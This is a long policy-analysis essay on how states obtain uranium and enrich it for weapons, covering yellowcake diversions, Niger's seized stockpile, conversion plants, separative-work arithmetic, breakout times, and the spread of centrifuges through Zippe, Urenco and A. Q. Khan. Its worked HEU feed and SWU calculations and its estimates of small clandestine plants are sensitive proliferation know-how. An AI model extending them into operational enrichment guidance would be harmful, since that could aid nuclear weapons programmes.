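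Earlier accounting makes it harder to feed a clandestine enrichment plant with uranium from a declared mill, but it can do little about small losses. Ten tonnes is less than 0.05% of what Kazakhstan mined in 2024, and a mine's books are unlikely to reliably reveal a discrepancy that small.

### Uranium that went astray

In the best-known diversion of yellowcake, the freighter *Scheersberg A* left Antwerp for Genoa in November 1968 with about 200 tonnes of it in drums marked "Plumbat", a name that suggests a lead product. A West German company had bought the uranium from a Belgian one, supposedly for processing in Italy, but the cargo never arrived. Most accounts hold that Israeli intelligence arranged the purchase and moved the drums to another ship in the Mediterranean. Euratom, the European body responsible for supervising the material, noticed that it was missing, but the public did not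 learn of the loss until 1977.

Israel has not confirmed the story. If it is true, the shipment brought Israel about 17 significant quantities. Grape, Branger and colleagues (2025) write in *Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons* that Israel's reactor at Dimona has used both imported and domestic uranium.

Iran imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium from China in 1991, including a tonne of uranium hexafluoride. It failed to report the purchase to the IAEA and acknowledged it only in 2003.

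In 2003, the American and British governments alleged that Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa. The case included documents describing a sale by Niger of 500 tonnes a year. In March, the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that the documents were not authentic. One letter, dated 2000, carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. A British inquiry later defended the broader claim on the basis of other intelligence, but the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. Analysts could also have learned little from the alleged purchase about how close Iraq was to a bomb, because Iraq already had about 550 tonnes of yellowcake in storage, known to the IAEA, and no working plant to enrich it.

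In March 2023 IAEA inspectors found that ten drums containing about 2.5 tonnes of natural uranium were missing from a store in southern Libya that the government in Tripoli did not control. Forces loyal to the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar said within days that they had found the drums about five kilometres away, and the agency soon accounted for most of the material. The missing uranium came from stocks left over from Muammar Gaddafi's rule and amounted to a quarter of a significant quantity.

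#### Niger since 2023

The current dispute over Niger's uranium is much larger. After a coup in July 2023, the military government revoked mining permits held by Orano, the French state-owned nuclear company, and in June 2025 it nationalised Somaïr, the company that ran the Arlit mine. In September an international arbitration tribunal ordered Niger not to sell or transfer Somaïr's uranium. Two months later Orano (2025) learned from the press that a shipment had left the site. A security source quoted in *Orano says uranium convoy from seized Niger mine poses safety risks* by Adombila put the shipment at about 1,050 tons. Yellowcake is about 85 percent uranium, so this amounted to some 90 significant quantities.

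The convoy got as far as an air base next to the airport in Niamey, the capital. Niger held talks with interested buyers from Russia, China, the United States and the United Arab Emirates, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in *Niger stockpiled 1,000t of yellowcake at military base*. *Niger attack endangered uranium stockpile near main airport* describes how gunmen attacked the airport area in January 2026 and came dangerously close to the stockpile.

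By the end of May, Niger had exported no uranium since the nationalisation, and more than 1,800 tonnes, worth about $380 million, remained in the country (Hessoun, 2026, *Uranium du Niger*). The government has nevertheless kept the mine. In August it gave the Arlit permit to a new state company (World Nuclear News, 2026, *Niger awards Arlit uranium mining permit to state-owned company*). On 1 October the mining minister received two companies linked to Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation. The uranium at Niamey was still for sale (Amoussou, 2026, *Uranium : le Niger accélère les échanges avec la Russie*).

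Niger's government seized a uranium mine but could not sell the uranium. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Niger Can Seize Uranium but Cannot Sell It* (2026) attributes this to the difficulty of getting it out of the country. Niger is landlocked. It had closed its border with Benin, jihadists threatened the road through Burkina Faso, and Togo became reluctant to let the cargo through once French prosecutors began treating it as stolen. A Russian ship waited off the Togolese port of Lomé for weeks and left empty. Exporting uranium in bulk requires a port, a ship and an insurer, whereas smugglers can carry gold out of the region in suitcases.

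This is decent evidence that the uranium trade is hard to enter without other countries' cooperation. But much of the resistance came from a commercial lawsuit and Niger's quarrels with its neighbours, and Niger was openly trying to sell a thousand tonnes. A weapons programme would need about a hundredth of that. IAEA oversight of the mine had also continued after the coup. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, visited the mine when the state already had operational control and stressed that inspectors would keep coming, according to World Nuclear News' *Niger can count on IAEA support, Grossi says during visit*.

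### Conversion

A conversion plant purifies yellowcake and combines it with fluorine to make the uranium hexafluoride that enrichment plants use. *Uranium market*, published by Yellow Cake, a company that holds uranium for investors, describes conversion as concentrated in relatively few locations. The large commercial plants are in Canada, France, Russia, China and the United States.

There are few uranium conversion plants, mainly for commercial reasons. One plant can supply dozens of reactors, and conversion accounts for only a small part of the cost of fuel, so a newcomer has little to gain. Plants are also expensive to license and run because they handle toxic and corrosive fluorine compounds. When prices were low, the only American plant, at Metropolis, Illinois, stood idle from 2017 to 2023.

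A conversion plant for a weapons program does not need to make a profit, so it can be much smaller than a commercial one. Iran built its own plant at Isfahan, which Israel and the United States bombed in 2025. Libya tried to avoid conversion by buying uranium hexafluoride through A. Q. Khan's network. The plutonium route does not require hexafluoride if the reactor runs on natural uranium, though the state must still purify the uranium and make it into fuel. North Korea has a plant that can turn ore into uranium dioxide for this purpose.

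Conversion is more useful as a place to inspect than as an obstacle. Nearly all uranium bound for enrichment passes through it, and the product is subject to full accounting. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Uranium Conversion Plants* notes that a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must submit preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. If inspectors find an undeclared conversion plant, they do not have to prove what it was for. The consultants of 1946 saw the same advantage in banning national mines.

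### Home supplies

A state with its own uranium ore can avoid the uranium trade, and most states that have tried to build a bomb had some ore. Grape and colleagues studied ten weapons programmes and found that uranium resources affected the choice between HEU and plutonium in only one, that of Sweden, which had its own uranium and experience with reactors and chose plutonium. The others generally had enough uranium for either route. None of the ten appears to have ended for lack of uranium, though the sample leaves out any government that never started a programme because it had no uranium.

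A government does not need high-grade ore to produce fissile material. Hessoun's valuation of the stock in Niger is equivalent to about $2 million for 10 tonnes. A government could pay several times that to mine poor deposits at home, and the expense would still be small compared with the cost of an enrichment plant or a reactor. This weakened the Trust's position, because its control of the market was strongest where ore was cheap to mine.

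Some uranium comes from mines and factories whose main product is something else. This by-product uranium made up about 5 percent of world uranium output in 2024, and Olympic Dam, an Australian copper mine, produced 2,693 tonnes. Iraq bought uranium on the open market and also ran a large, successful project to extract it from phosphates, the raw material of fertiliser. Coal, mineral sands and rare-earth ores can also contain traces of uranium. The Stimson Center points out that states without a comprehensive safeguards agreement are not legally required to track such sources.

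A shortage of uranium can still limit the size of an arsenal. Pakistan mines little uranium, and Grape and colleagues think this restricts how much it can enrich and how much fuel it can make for its military reactors. Pakistan has nevertheless built a significant stockpile of weapons over four decades.

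## How uranium is enriched

Ten tonnes of natural uranium contain about 71 kg of uranium-235, nearly three times the significant quantity for HEU. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, most of which an enrichment plant has to remove. Laboratories routinely separate isotopes for medicine and biology, but in tiny amounts. Krass (1983) notes in *Uranium Enrichment and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* that a biological laboratory would consider a gram of purified isotope a lot, and that uranium and hydrogen are the only elements whose isotopes have had to be separated in millions of kilograms.

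### Why the two isotopes are hard to separate

Both isotopes of uranium have 92 electrons in almost exactly the same arrangement, so they react very similarly and most enrichment methods have to rely on their difference in mass. Most plants use uranium hexafluoride gas, in which six fluorine atoms add the same mass to every molecule and make the relative difference smaller. A molecule containing uranium-235 has a mass of 349 units, and one containing uranium-238 has a mass of 352. At a given temperature both kinds have the same average energy of motion, so the lighter molecules move faster, but only by about 0.4 percent because speed varies inversely with the square root of mass.

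About 1.7 billion years ago, natural uranium contained slightly more than 3 percent uranium-235, close to what power reactors use today, so it could have fueled a reactor without enrichment. A rich seam under what is now Gabon started a chain reaction by itself. The proportion has since fallen because uranium-235 decays faster than uranium-238. Krass describes enrichment as an elaborate way of making up for this loss.

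### Calutrons, diffusion and centrifuges

Calutrons, the electromagnetic machines that Iraq later revived, produced the first HEU in quantity. A calutron gives uranium atoms an electric charge and sends them through a magnetic field, where the lighter atoms follow a tighter curve and land in a separate collector. It separates the isotopes well but handles very little uranium. Krass estimates that a single machine might need hundreds of years to make enough HEU for one bomb.

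The Manhattan Project therefore built hundreds of calutrons at its Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge. The magnets needed so much copper that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project 2010* (2010). The first set of machines leaked, slipped out of line and short-circuited, and Groves shut it down in December 1943. In this case, at least, the scarce skill was designing the calutrons and getting them to work, and running them took much less training. According to the National Park Service, many of the operators were young women just out of high school. They outproduced the physicists from Berkeley, who kept stopping to investigate small movements of the dials.

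Gaseous diffusion relies on the 0.4 percent difference in speed. Pumps force the gas through a membrane full of pores, and the faster molecules get through slightly more often. The slightly enriched gas then goes on to the next membrane. Each stage has to compress the gas and remove the resulting heat, which takes an enormous amount of electricity. The wartime diffusion plant, K-25, was half a mile long and the largest building in the world at the time. More than a third of the construction was complete by June 1944, although nobody had yet made a suitable membrane.

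The K-25 diffusion plant did only part of the enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb, but diffusion replaced the calutrons after the war. All five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT used it. Krass concludes from this record that diffusion was highly prone to proliferation, despite its cost. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* includes an estimate that enrichment plants used 7 percent of American electricity at the height of the Cold War. A French diffusion plant that closed in 2012 used most of the output of a four-reactor power station.

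A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride in a cylinder, and the heavier molecules become slightly more concentrated near the wall. Spinning creates a large difference in pressure between the wall and the middle, and molecules of different mass diffuse against that pressure at different rates. Krass points out that spinning alone would not separate the isotopes, because it accelerates every molecule outwards at the same rate. The separation depends on the absolute difference in mass, which is three atomic mass units, and increases with the speed of rotation. Engineers could therefore keep improving centrifuges by spinning them faster, whereas the ratio of the two masses sets a fixed limit on the separation in one gaseous diffusion stage.

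Frederick Lindemann and Francis Aston suggested the centrifuge method in 1919, and Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia used it to separate chlorine isotopes in 1934. The Manhattan Project cancelled its centrifuge work in November 1942, when nobody could make the machines run reliably at the necessary speed. Industry adopted centrifuges in the 1960s. By 2007 they did 72 percent of the world's enrichment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*. The last diffusion plant, at Paducah in Kentucky, closed in 2013. Every commercial enrichment plant now operating uses centrifuges, though companies are developing laser methods.

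### Why centrifuges need fewer stages

The separation factor measures how well a single stage works. It is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the enriched stream, divided by the same ratio in the depleted stream. A factor of 1 would mean no separation. Wood, Glaser and Kemp, in Physics Today, give a range of 1.2 to 1.5 for centrifuges and a maximum of 1.004 for gaseous diffusion.

Each stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238, so a small difference in the gain per stage greatly changes the number of stages needed. Natural uranium has one atom of uranium-235 for about 140 of uranium-238, and 90 percent HEU has nine atoms of uranium-235 for each atom of uranium-238, so the ratio has to rise about 1,260 times. That would take about 40 stages in a row if each multiplied the ratio by 1.2, and almost 1,800 if each multiplied it by 1.004.

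This is only a rough guide, because a stage enriches the gas fed into it by less than the full separation factor, but the real figures show much the same contrast. Wood, Glaser and Kemp estimate that even first-generation centrifuges need only 30 to 40 stages to reach weapons-grade enrichment, while K-25 had 2,892 stages. A centrifuge plant still needs many machines working side by side, because each one handles very little gas.

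### Separative work

The number of stages depends on the enrichment method, but the separative work unit (SWU) measures the amount of separation regardless of method, so engineers can use it to compare different kinds of plants.

Any enrichment plant takes in feed and turns it into an enriched product and depleted "tails". Let F, P and W be the weights of uranium in the feed, product and tails in kilograms, and let f, p and w be the fractions of uranium-235 in each. Ignoring losses, what goes in must come out, both for uranium as a whole and for uranium-235:

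F = P + W

F × f = P × p + W × w

Together these give the feed needed for a chosen amount of product:

F = P × (p − w) / (f − w)

The work depends on a "value function", which the physicist Paul Dirac derived:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)]

Here x is the fraction of uranium-235 in a stream and ln is the natural logarithm. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. The separative work, U, is the total value of the two streams that come out, minus the value of the feed:

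U = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

Because V is a pure number, the result is in kilograms, which people write as SWU. SWU do not measure energy, and a given number of them takes far more electricity in some kinds of plant than in others.

This example uses 27.8 kg of HEU at 90 percent, which contains 25 kg of uranium-235, or one significant quantity. The feed is natural uranium (f = 0.00711), and the tails contain 0.3 percent uranium-235 (w = 0.003).

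F = 27.8 × (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 6,070 kg

W = F − P ≈ 6,040 kg

The value function is about 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so

U = 27.8 × 1.758 + 6,040 × 5.771 − 6,070 × 4.869 ≈ 5,400 SWU

The plant therefore needs about 6 tonnes of natural uranium and 5,400 SWU. The feed contains 43 kg of uranium-235, of which 18 kg ends up in the tails. Recovering more of it takes more enrichment work. With tails of 0.2 percent, the plant would need only 4.9 tonnes of feed to make the same HEU, but about 6,300 SWU. Commercial companies choose their tails based on the relative prices of uranium and enrichment.

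### Most of the work comes first

The same formulas show how much of the work is complete when the uranium reaches each level of enrichment. The table follows the 27.8 kg example, with tails of 0.3 percent throughout.

| Uranium-235 content | Uranium-238 atoms per atom of uranium-235 | Uranium remaining | Work done | Share of total work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 percent (natural) | 140 | 6,070 kg | 0 | 0 |
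| 5 percent | 19 | 530 kg | 3,820 SWU | 71 percent |
| 20 percent | 4 | 127 kg | 4,850 SWU | 90 percent |
| 60 percent | 0.7 | 42 kg | 5,240 SWU | 98 percent |
| 90 percent | 0.1 | 27.8 kg | 5,360 SWU | 100 percent |

The percentages in the first column are a misleading measure of progress. Going from 0.7 to 5 percent removes about 5.5 tonnes of material, nearly all of it uranium-238, while going from 60 to 90 percent removes only 14 kg. Even the thermal diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, a wartime stopgap that raised uranium only to 0.89 percent before passing it on, did about 12 percent of the work by this calculation.

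Published figures for the later steps vary slightly. Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, finds that 71 percent of the work needed to reach 93 percent enrichment is complete at 5 percent enrichment, and 97 percent is complete at 60 percent enrichment. Goldston (2026), in *Iran’s Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, puts the share of work complete at 60 percent enrichment at 99 percent. Goldston's figures imply that the last step leaves much more uranium-235 in the tails, which saves work but produces less weapons-grade uranium from the same stock.

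The 20 percent line between LEU and HEU therefore comes late in the process, with nine-tenths of the separative work already complete.

### From reactor fuel to breakout

A typical large power reactor needs about 140,000 SWU a year, according to the World Nuclear Association. Holdren estimates that the reactor uses about 20 tonnes of LEU a year, and each kilogram takes about 7 SWU to produce. The same amount of enrichment work could produce 26 significant quantities of HEU from natural uranium, which is consistent with Wood, Glaser and Kemp's estimate of dozens of weapons a year.

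In theory, a plant of that size could produce one significant quantity from natural uranium in 14 days. Starting from its own 5 percent product, it would need only about 1,540 SWU, or four days' work, and 530 kg of LEU, less than 3 percent of what the reactor needs in a year.

This is the arithmetic behind breakout, in which a state uses its declared plants or stocks to make weapons-grade material before others can respond. A plant that fuels a single reactor could in theory do this within a month, the time the IAEA allows itself to detect a diversion of HEU. The times are minimums, because they don't account for losses or for switching a plant from making LEU to making HEU. The HEU would also still be a gas, which the state would have to turn into metal and then into a weapon. Wood, Glaser and Kemp nevertheless thought that a centrifuge plant could begin converting its own LEU to HEU within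 days.

Breakout time at a smaller plant depends much more on the uranium already stockpiled. At 5,000 SWU a year, producing one significant quantity would take about 13 months from natural uranium, under four months from 5 percent uranium, and just over five weeks from 20 percent. Negotiators who want to lengthen breakout time can therefore limit stocks and enrichment levels as well as the number of centrifuges. Wood, Glaser and Kemp recommend storing LEU away from the plant as an oxide, which cannot be fed directly into a centrifuge. They add that this works only for small plants, because a large one could break out with natural uranium.

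A country that builds an enrichment plant for fuel therefore also gains a latent ability to make HEU, whether or not it wants a weapon. The plant's cost is not a reliable clue to the country's intentions. Buying enrichment abroad is often cheaper than building a national plant, but enrichment is a small part of the price of nuclear electricity. Wood, Glaser and Kemp calculate that paying three times the market price for enrichment would raise the final cost of nuclear power by less than 10 percent. A government could reasonably defend that increase as insurance against losing its foreign supply.

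### What the centrifuge changed

The example requires 5,400 SWU whether the enrichment is done with calutrons, a diffusion plant or centrifuges. Centrifuges reduced what a country has to build and run to do that work.

| | Gaseous diffusion | Gas centrifuge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stages needed for reactor fuel | about 1,400 | 10 to 20 |
| Electricity per SWU | about 2,500 kWh | about 50 kWh |
| Electricity for 27.8 kg of HEU | about 13 million kWh | about 270,000 kWh |
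| Time needed to reach steady output | weeks or months | minutes |

Calutrons use about ten times as much electricity as diffusion, or roughly 130 million kWh for the same HEU. Spread over a year, the centrifuge figure averages 31 kilowatts, about what 25 American homes use. Holdren gives a higher figure for modern centrifuges, 100 to 150 kWh per SWU, but even then diffusion needs around 20 times as much electricity. At Paducah, electricity made up 70 percent of production costs.

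Plants also became smaller. The number of stages depends on the level of enrichment and hardly at all on the amount produced, so a diffusion plant needs thousands of stages even to make a little HEU. A centrifuge plant can start small and grow. Krass wrote in 1983 that a centrifuge plant making enough HEU for several weapons a year would need only a few thousand square metres of floor space, including supporting equipment. K-25 had about 186,000 square metres, though it produced much more.

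Centrifuges shortened the starting time because they contain so little gas. In any enrichment plant, the concentration of uranium-235 has to build up through the stages before useful product comes out. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the Manhattan Project, warned that this might take weeks or months in a plant that held a lot of material. The long starting time also made diffusion plants poorly suited to breakout. Krass considered it "utterly impractical" to feed a diffusion plant's product back through for further enrichment, but thought this was realistic in a small centrifuge plant.

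With centrifuges, a country no longer needed a building half a mile long or the output of a power station to enrich uranium, but the machines remained difficult to make. Krass noted that manufacturers kept the designs of modern centrifuges secret, and that a country with stolen drawings would still need money, engineers and a capable industry.

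## How centrifuges spread

The Manhattan Project gave up on centrifuges because they kept breaking down, and for more than a decade American officials took little interest in them. Captives in the Soviet Union made the machine reliable. According to *Tracking the technology* in Nuclear Engineering International, the German physicist Manfred von Ardenne got Gernot Zippe, an Austrian, out of a Soviet detention camp in the summer of 1946 and took him to an institute at Sukhumi, on the Black Sea. Zippe ran the centrifuge experiments there under Max Steenbeck. A prisoner who later returned to Germany told the CIA that one of the scientists had not expected the method ever to work on an industrial scale.

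By the mid-1950s the group had a small centrifuge that was simpler and more dependable than anything in the West. Wellerstein (2012), in *Zippe's Centrifuges*, summarises a history of the machine by Scott Kemp, who co-wrote the Physics Today article. Kemp found that most of the improvements used engineering ideas from around 1900, and that all of them were older than the Manhattan Project. So the wartime engineers had the tools and materials they needed but not the right design. In this case the obstacle was knowledge of how to make the material, not of how to make the bomb.

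Zippe left the Soviet Union in 1956. Early the next year the US Atomic Energy Commission brought him to Washington, where he described the Soviet programme in full, and from 1958 to 1960 he reproduced his machine at the University of Virginia. The work was unclassified, and his progress reports included diagrams and photographs. The commission then paid Union Carbide, the company that ran Oak Ridge, to build a cascade, in which centrifuges are connected so that each stage feeds the next. Within 15 months a team of no more than 15 people had learned to make every component and had a cascade running.

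### Who else could do it

The commission also wanted to know how quickly other countries could follow. National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) reproduces two secret studies, from 1960 and 1964, in which Union Carbide sorted countries into three classes by their industry and education. Union Carbide estimated how long a country would need to start producing HEU for weapons in a small plant.

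| Class of country | Examples | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, working alone | 1964 estimate, with knowledge of American work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X: highly industrial | West Germany, Sweden, Japan | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Y: limited industry | Brazil, India, Israel | 6.5 years | about 9 years | about 7 years |
| Z: little industry | Egypt, Cuba, Pakistan | 8 years, with help from a class X country | not possible | about 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

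The 1960 team concluded that a small secret plant, enough for a few weapons, would not be too difficult to build. They had little evidence, since they knew of nobody who had run even two centrifuges connected together. The time estimates became longer in 1964, even though Union Carbide's own small team had succeeded quickly. One likely reason is that building a plant takes much more work than getting a cascade running in a laboratory. The Americans had also started with Zippe's help, which other countries would not have.

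The commission's staff also compared centrifuges with the plutonium route and rated centrifuges slightly more attractive to a new nuclear state. Reactors had a proven record, but they needed more workers, more uranium and more specialised equipment, and were harder to hide.

### The attempt at secrecy

The United States had already tried once to keep centrifuges from spreading. Burr (2015), who directs the National Security Archive's nuclear history project, describes how Brazil set out in 1954 to buy three small centrifuges from a firm in occupied West Germany. Brazil secretly sent three chemists to learn from the physicist Wilhelm Groth, but it openly asked the occupation authorities to approve the sale, and they refused at American urging. The occupation ended soon afterwards, and Brazil got its machines a few years later.

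By 1960 the commission believed that about twenty countries could build a centrifuge plant. The research in West Germany and the Netherlands was commercial and unclassified, so American officials went to Bonn, The Hague and London that July to ask for secrecy. The Germans worried that classifying the work would make it look like a weapons programme, which they had promised not to have. They agreed anyway, and the Dutch followed in early 1961. The British had already classified their research. People later called this unwritten understanding the "gentlemen's agreement".

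Few of those involved expected the effort to keep centrifuges secret to achieve much. John McCone, the commission's chairman, told a congressional committee that controlling the technology might be almost impossible but was "worth trying". British experts pointed out that the published literature might already be enough to build inefficient centrifuges that could make HEU. The American team accepted this but replied, as the Dutch scientist Jacob Kistemaker had told them earlier, that the practical know-how had not been published. The four governments classified mainly new and improved machines, because it was too late to keep the basic one secret. The secrecy effort also leaked. The New York Times and The Washington Post both put the story on their front pages in October 1960, which publicized how promising centrifuges were.

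### Urenco and A. Q. Khan

West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain wanted reactor fuel that did not depend on the United States, which then had a near-monopoly on enrichment. On 4 March 1970 they signed the Treaty of Almelo, agreeing to develop centrifuges together, and in 1971 their industrial partners founded Urenco to sell enrichment to power companies. Urenco was set up to make only LEU.

Urenco's centrifuge technology leaked through a subcontractor. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch laboratory that did engineering for Urenco's Dutch partner. A veteran of the programme told Nuclear Engineering International that the Dutch gave Khan access to extensive design data because they were in a hurry to set up a German centrifuge after the treaty. Khan left for Pakistan in 1975 with designs for several machines.

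Pakistan had decided on a weapons programme in about 1972. It had the drawings but not the industry to make the parts, so agents working from its embassies bought equipment from companies in Europe and elsewhere. Much of this equipment was dual-use, meaning it also had civilian uses. The United States made only half-hearted attempts to interfere because it had other Cold War priorities in the region. Western intelligence agencies later estimated the capacity of Pakistan's plant at 9,000 to 15,000 SWU a year, enough for about two or three significant quantities of HEU at 5,400 SWU each.

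Urenco's technology leaked again in the 1980s, this time without Khan's involvement. At least two experts from MAN Technologie, a German company that worked with Urenco, gave Iraq blueprints and advice. The full extent of their help became known only after the 1991 Gulf War.

### From buying to selling

A network that could buy centrifuge parts for Pakistan could also supply other customers. Khan and his associates dealt with at least three.

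| Customer | What it received | What it had by 2003 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iran | Blueprints in about 1987, then some 2,000 components and a few subassemblies through foreign intermediaries | Its first centrifuges installed at Natanz, 18 years after the programme began |
| Libya | Twenty assembled centrifuges and most parts for 200 more in 1997; two of a newer type in 2000; then deliveries from an order for 10,000 | No working plant |
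| North Korea | Designs, a few assembled centrifuges, depleted uranium gas and a shopping list for thousands more machines, mostly from the late 1990s | A programme whose extent was unknown |

Public disclosures and an intelligence operation brought down the network. An Iranian opposition group exposed the Natanz site in 2002, and in August 2003 Iran admitted to the IAEA that it had obtained centrifuge drawings abroad. American and British intelligence had known since 2000 that Khan was shipping equipment to Libya. According to Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, they had penetrated the network so thoroughly that they could track parts from the factory onto a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, which they stopped in 2003. Libya gave up its programme that December. Pakistan confirmed the sales at about the same time, and Khan confessed on television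 in February 2004.

The intelligence agencies let Khan's trade run for at least three years so they could watch it. By the time they shut it down, Iran and North Korea had what they needed to continue without him.

### Why Libya never got a plant

Libya had been trying to acquire centrifuges since the early 1980s. In its first attempt, it hired a European expert but never produced a working centrifuge. In its second, it tried to buy nearly everything, including a precision machine shop so that it could later make parts itself. In January 2004, IAEA inspectors found the newer components, the supporting equipment and the machine shop still in unopened boxes.

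Khan blamed his customers, saying that the Iranians and Libyans lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and technical know-how. Montgomery, a political scientist, adds that Khan had not sold them a very good product. The drawings he had taken from Urenco were incomplete and partly wrong, and Urenco had already abandoned the main design. He had no record of why Urenco's engineers had chosen particular materials or tolerances, so neither Pakistan nor its customers could easily work out what to do when something failed. Libya may also have cared less about the bomb than about having something to bargain with.

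Late delivery is a simpler explanation for part of Libya's failure. Parts from the large order began to arrive only in December 2002, a year before Libya gave up, and even a competent buyer would not have finished a plant by then. But that doesn't explain why Libya made so little progress with the twenty complete centrifuges it had owned since 1997, or in the fifteen years before that.

### North Korea, with similar parts

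North Korea received a package much like Libya's, according to an American official who had seen a CIA report on the subject. It did far more with the package than Libya did, choosing the better of the two Pakistani designs and, by Montgomery's account, probably making the parts itself by 2009. That year it expelled the IAEA's inspectors, and in November 2010 it showed American visitors a hall full of centrifuges at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex.

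North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's help did not bring it forward. The centrifuges gave the country a second source of fissile material, which it has been expanding since. In June 2025 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the agency's board that a new building at Yongbyon resembled the enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang. In its 2026 report the IAEA identified a new enrichment plant at Yongbyon with room for up to 28 cascades, and said that an expanded annex at Kangson had begun operating, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026).

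North Korea is expanding its original Yongbyon plant too, according to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports that builders began an extension in mid-September 2026 and had finished the exterior by late October.

The IAEA works from satellite images and open sources, including photographs in North Korean state media. These are good evidence of construction but much weaker evidence of how many centrifuges are running or how well, so nobody outside the country can reliably estimate HEU from the 28 possible cascades.

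The contrast between North Korea and Libya suggests that the buyer mattered more than the equipment. However, this is only one pair of countries, and North Korea had about a decade to absorb what it bought.

### Kemp's case against relying on controls

Since the 1970s, governments that export nuclear equipment have agreed through the Nuclear Suppliers Group on common lists of items that require an export licence. This policy is based on the assumption that countries outside the industrial world cannot make much progress without imports. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that this stopped being true for centrifuges decades ago. In his view, nearly every state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls could block.

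Kemp, who teaches nuclear engineering at MIT and once advised the State Department, based this on the history of centrifuge programmes around the world and on interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. The paper's abstract refers to twenty countries, while Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he had studied 21 programmes. Accounts of the successes vary as well:

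- Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, reports that 13 of the 20 states built enrichment facilities without outside help. Jenkins was Britain's ambassador to the IAEA.
- Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources".

These need not conflict, because a country could receive some help and still use few people. Either way, the figure is about two-thirds of the sample.

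Building a centrifuge plant takes few resources by the standards of the Manhattan Project. Kemp writes in a passage from the paper, reproduced in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), that since the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians have been able to build a plant that makes enough HEU for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and cost perhaps $20 million in 2014. Countries that developed their own simple centrifuges took two years on average to complete the design, while Pakistan took six years working from Khan's more complicated drawings.

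Kemp attributes the spread of centrifuges to better manufacturing around the world, since the machine itself has stayed the same. Manufacturing that was advanced in the 1950s is now ordinary, so many countries that Union Carbide would have put in class Y or Z have since caught up with the class X countries of 1960. He thinks the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. Running a research programme remains difficult, and he names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states held back by their own institutions.

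He would keep export controls because they make high-performance centrifuges harder to get, help block other routes to a bomb, and add to the problems of badly run programmes. But he concludes that they cannot prevent acquisition, and that governments should address the reasons states want nuclear weapons, mainly insecurity and the wish for status. Most countries that mastered the centrifuge, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb.

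### What the cases support

Montgomery looks at much of the same history and calls the spread of centrifuges a success for nonproliferation. Khan's designs drew Pakistan, Iran and Libya away from simpler machines they might have built sooner. Because all three depended on foreign suppliers for similar parts, intelligence agencies learned which purchases to look for. What they learned helped later in the sabotage of Iran's plant. North Korea also revealed its centrifuge work by ordering aluminium tubes of telltale dimensions.

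Part of this argument supports Kemp. If Khan's customers were slow because they bought a difficult machine, a state that built a simple one at home would avoid the delay and place fewer of the orders that expose a programme. Montgomery's claim that Khan slowed Pakistan down depends on Kemp's average of two years, and Pakistan probably couldn't have matched that in 1975. Union Carbide had put Pakistan in its lowest class and estimated that it would need about nine years with foreign help. Pakistan was making weapons-grade uranium by the mid-1980s, close to that estimate.

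The two-year figure covers only the time taken to complete a centrifuge design. A state then has to make the machines in large numbers and keep them running together for months, and several programmes got stuck at this stage. Iran started in 1985 and announced its first enrichment in a cascade 21 years later, in April 2006. Iraq started in the early 1980s and did not plan to have a 500-machine cascade running until 1996. A country that Kemp counts as having built centrifuges has therefore not necessarily shown that it could produce enough HEU for a bomb.

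His sample may also overstate what a typical state can do. A government that considered centrifuges and decided it couldn't build them would leave little trace, as would a small project that failed early. The independent successes include rich industrial countries such as Sweden, whose ability to build centrifuges nobody doubted. The states whose centrifuges have caused the most alarm since the 1970s, Pakistan, Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea, all relied on foreign designs, presumably because they had reasons to think they couldn't manage alone. Controls have delayed programs in states like these, often by a decade or more, but the delay was useful only when other governments acted during it, as they did with Libya and largely failed to do with Pakistan.

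Kemp's claim about "nearly all states" is difficult to test because few countries have both wanted a bomb and clearly been able to build centrifuges unaided. Brazil is the closest to a test case. Its military began a secret enrichment programme in 1979, and in 1987 the president announced that the navy had enriched uranium to a low level in centrifuges developed largely in Brazil. That took eight years, compared with Union Carbide's estimate of about nine for a class Y country working alone. Brazil then stopped short of a weapon, which Montgomery attributes to the lack of a clear motive.

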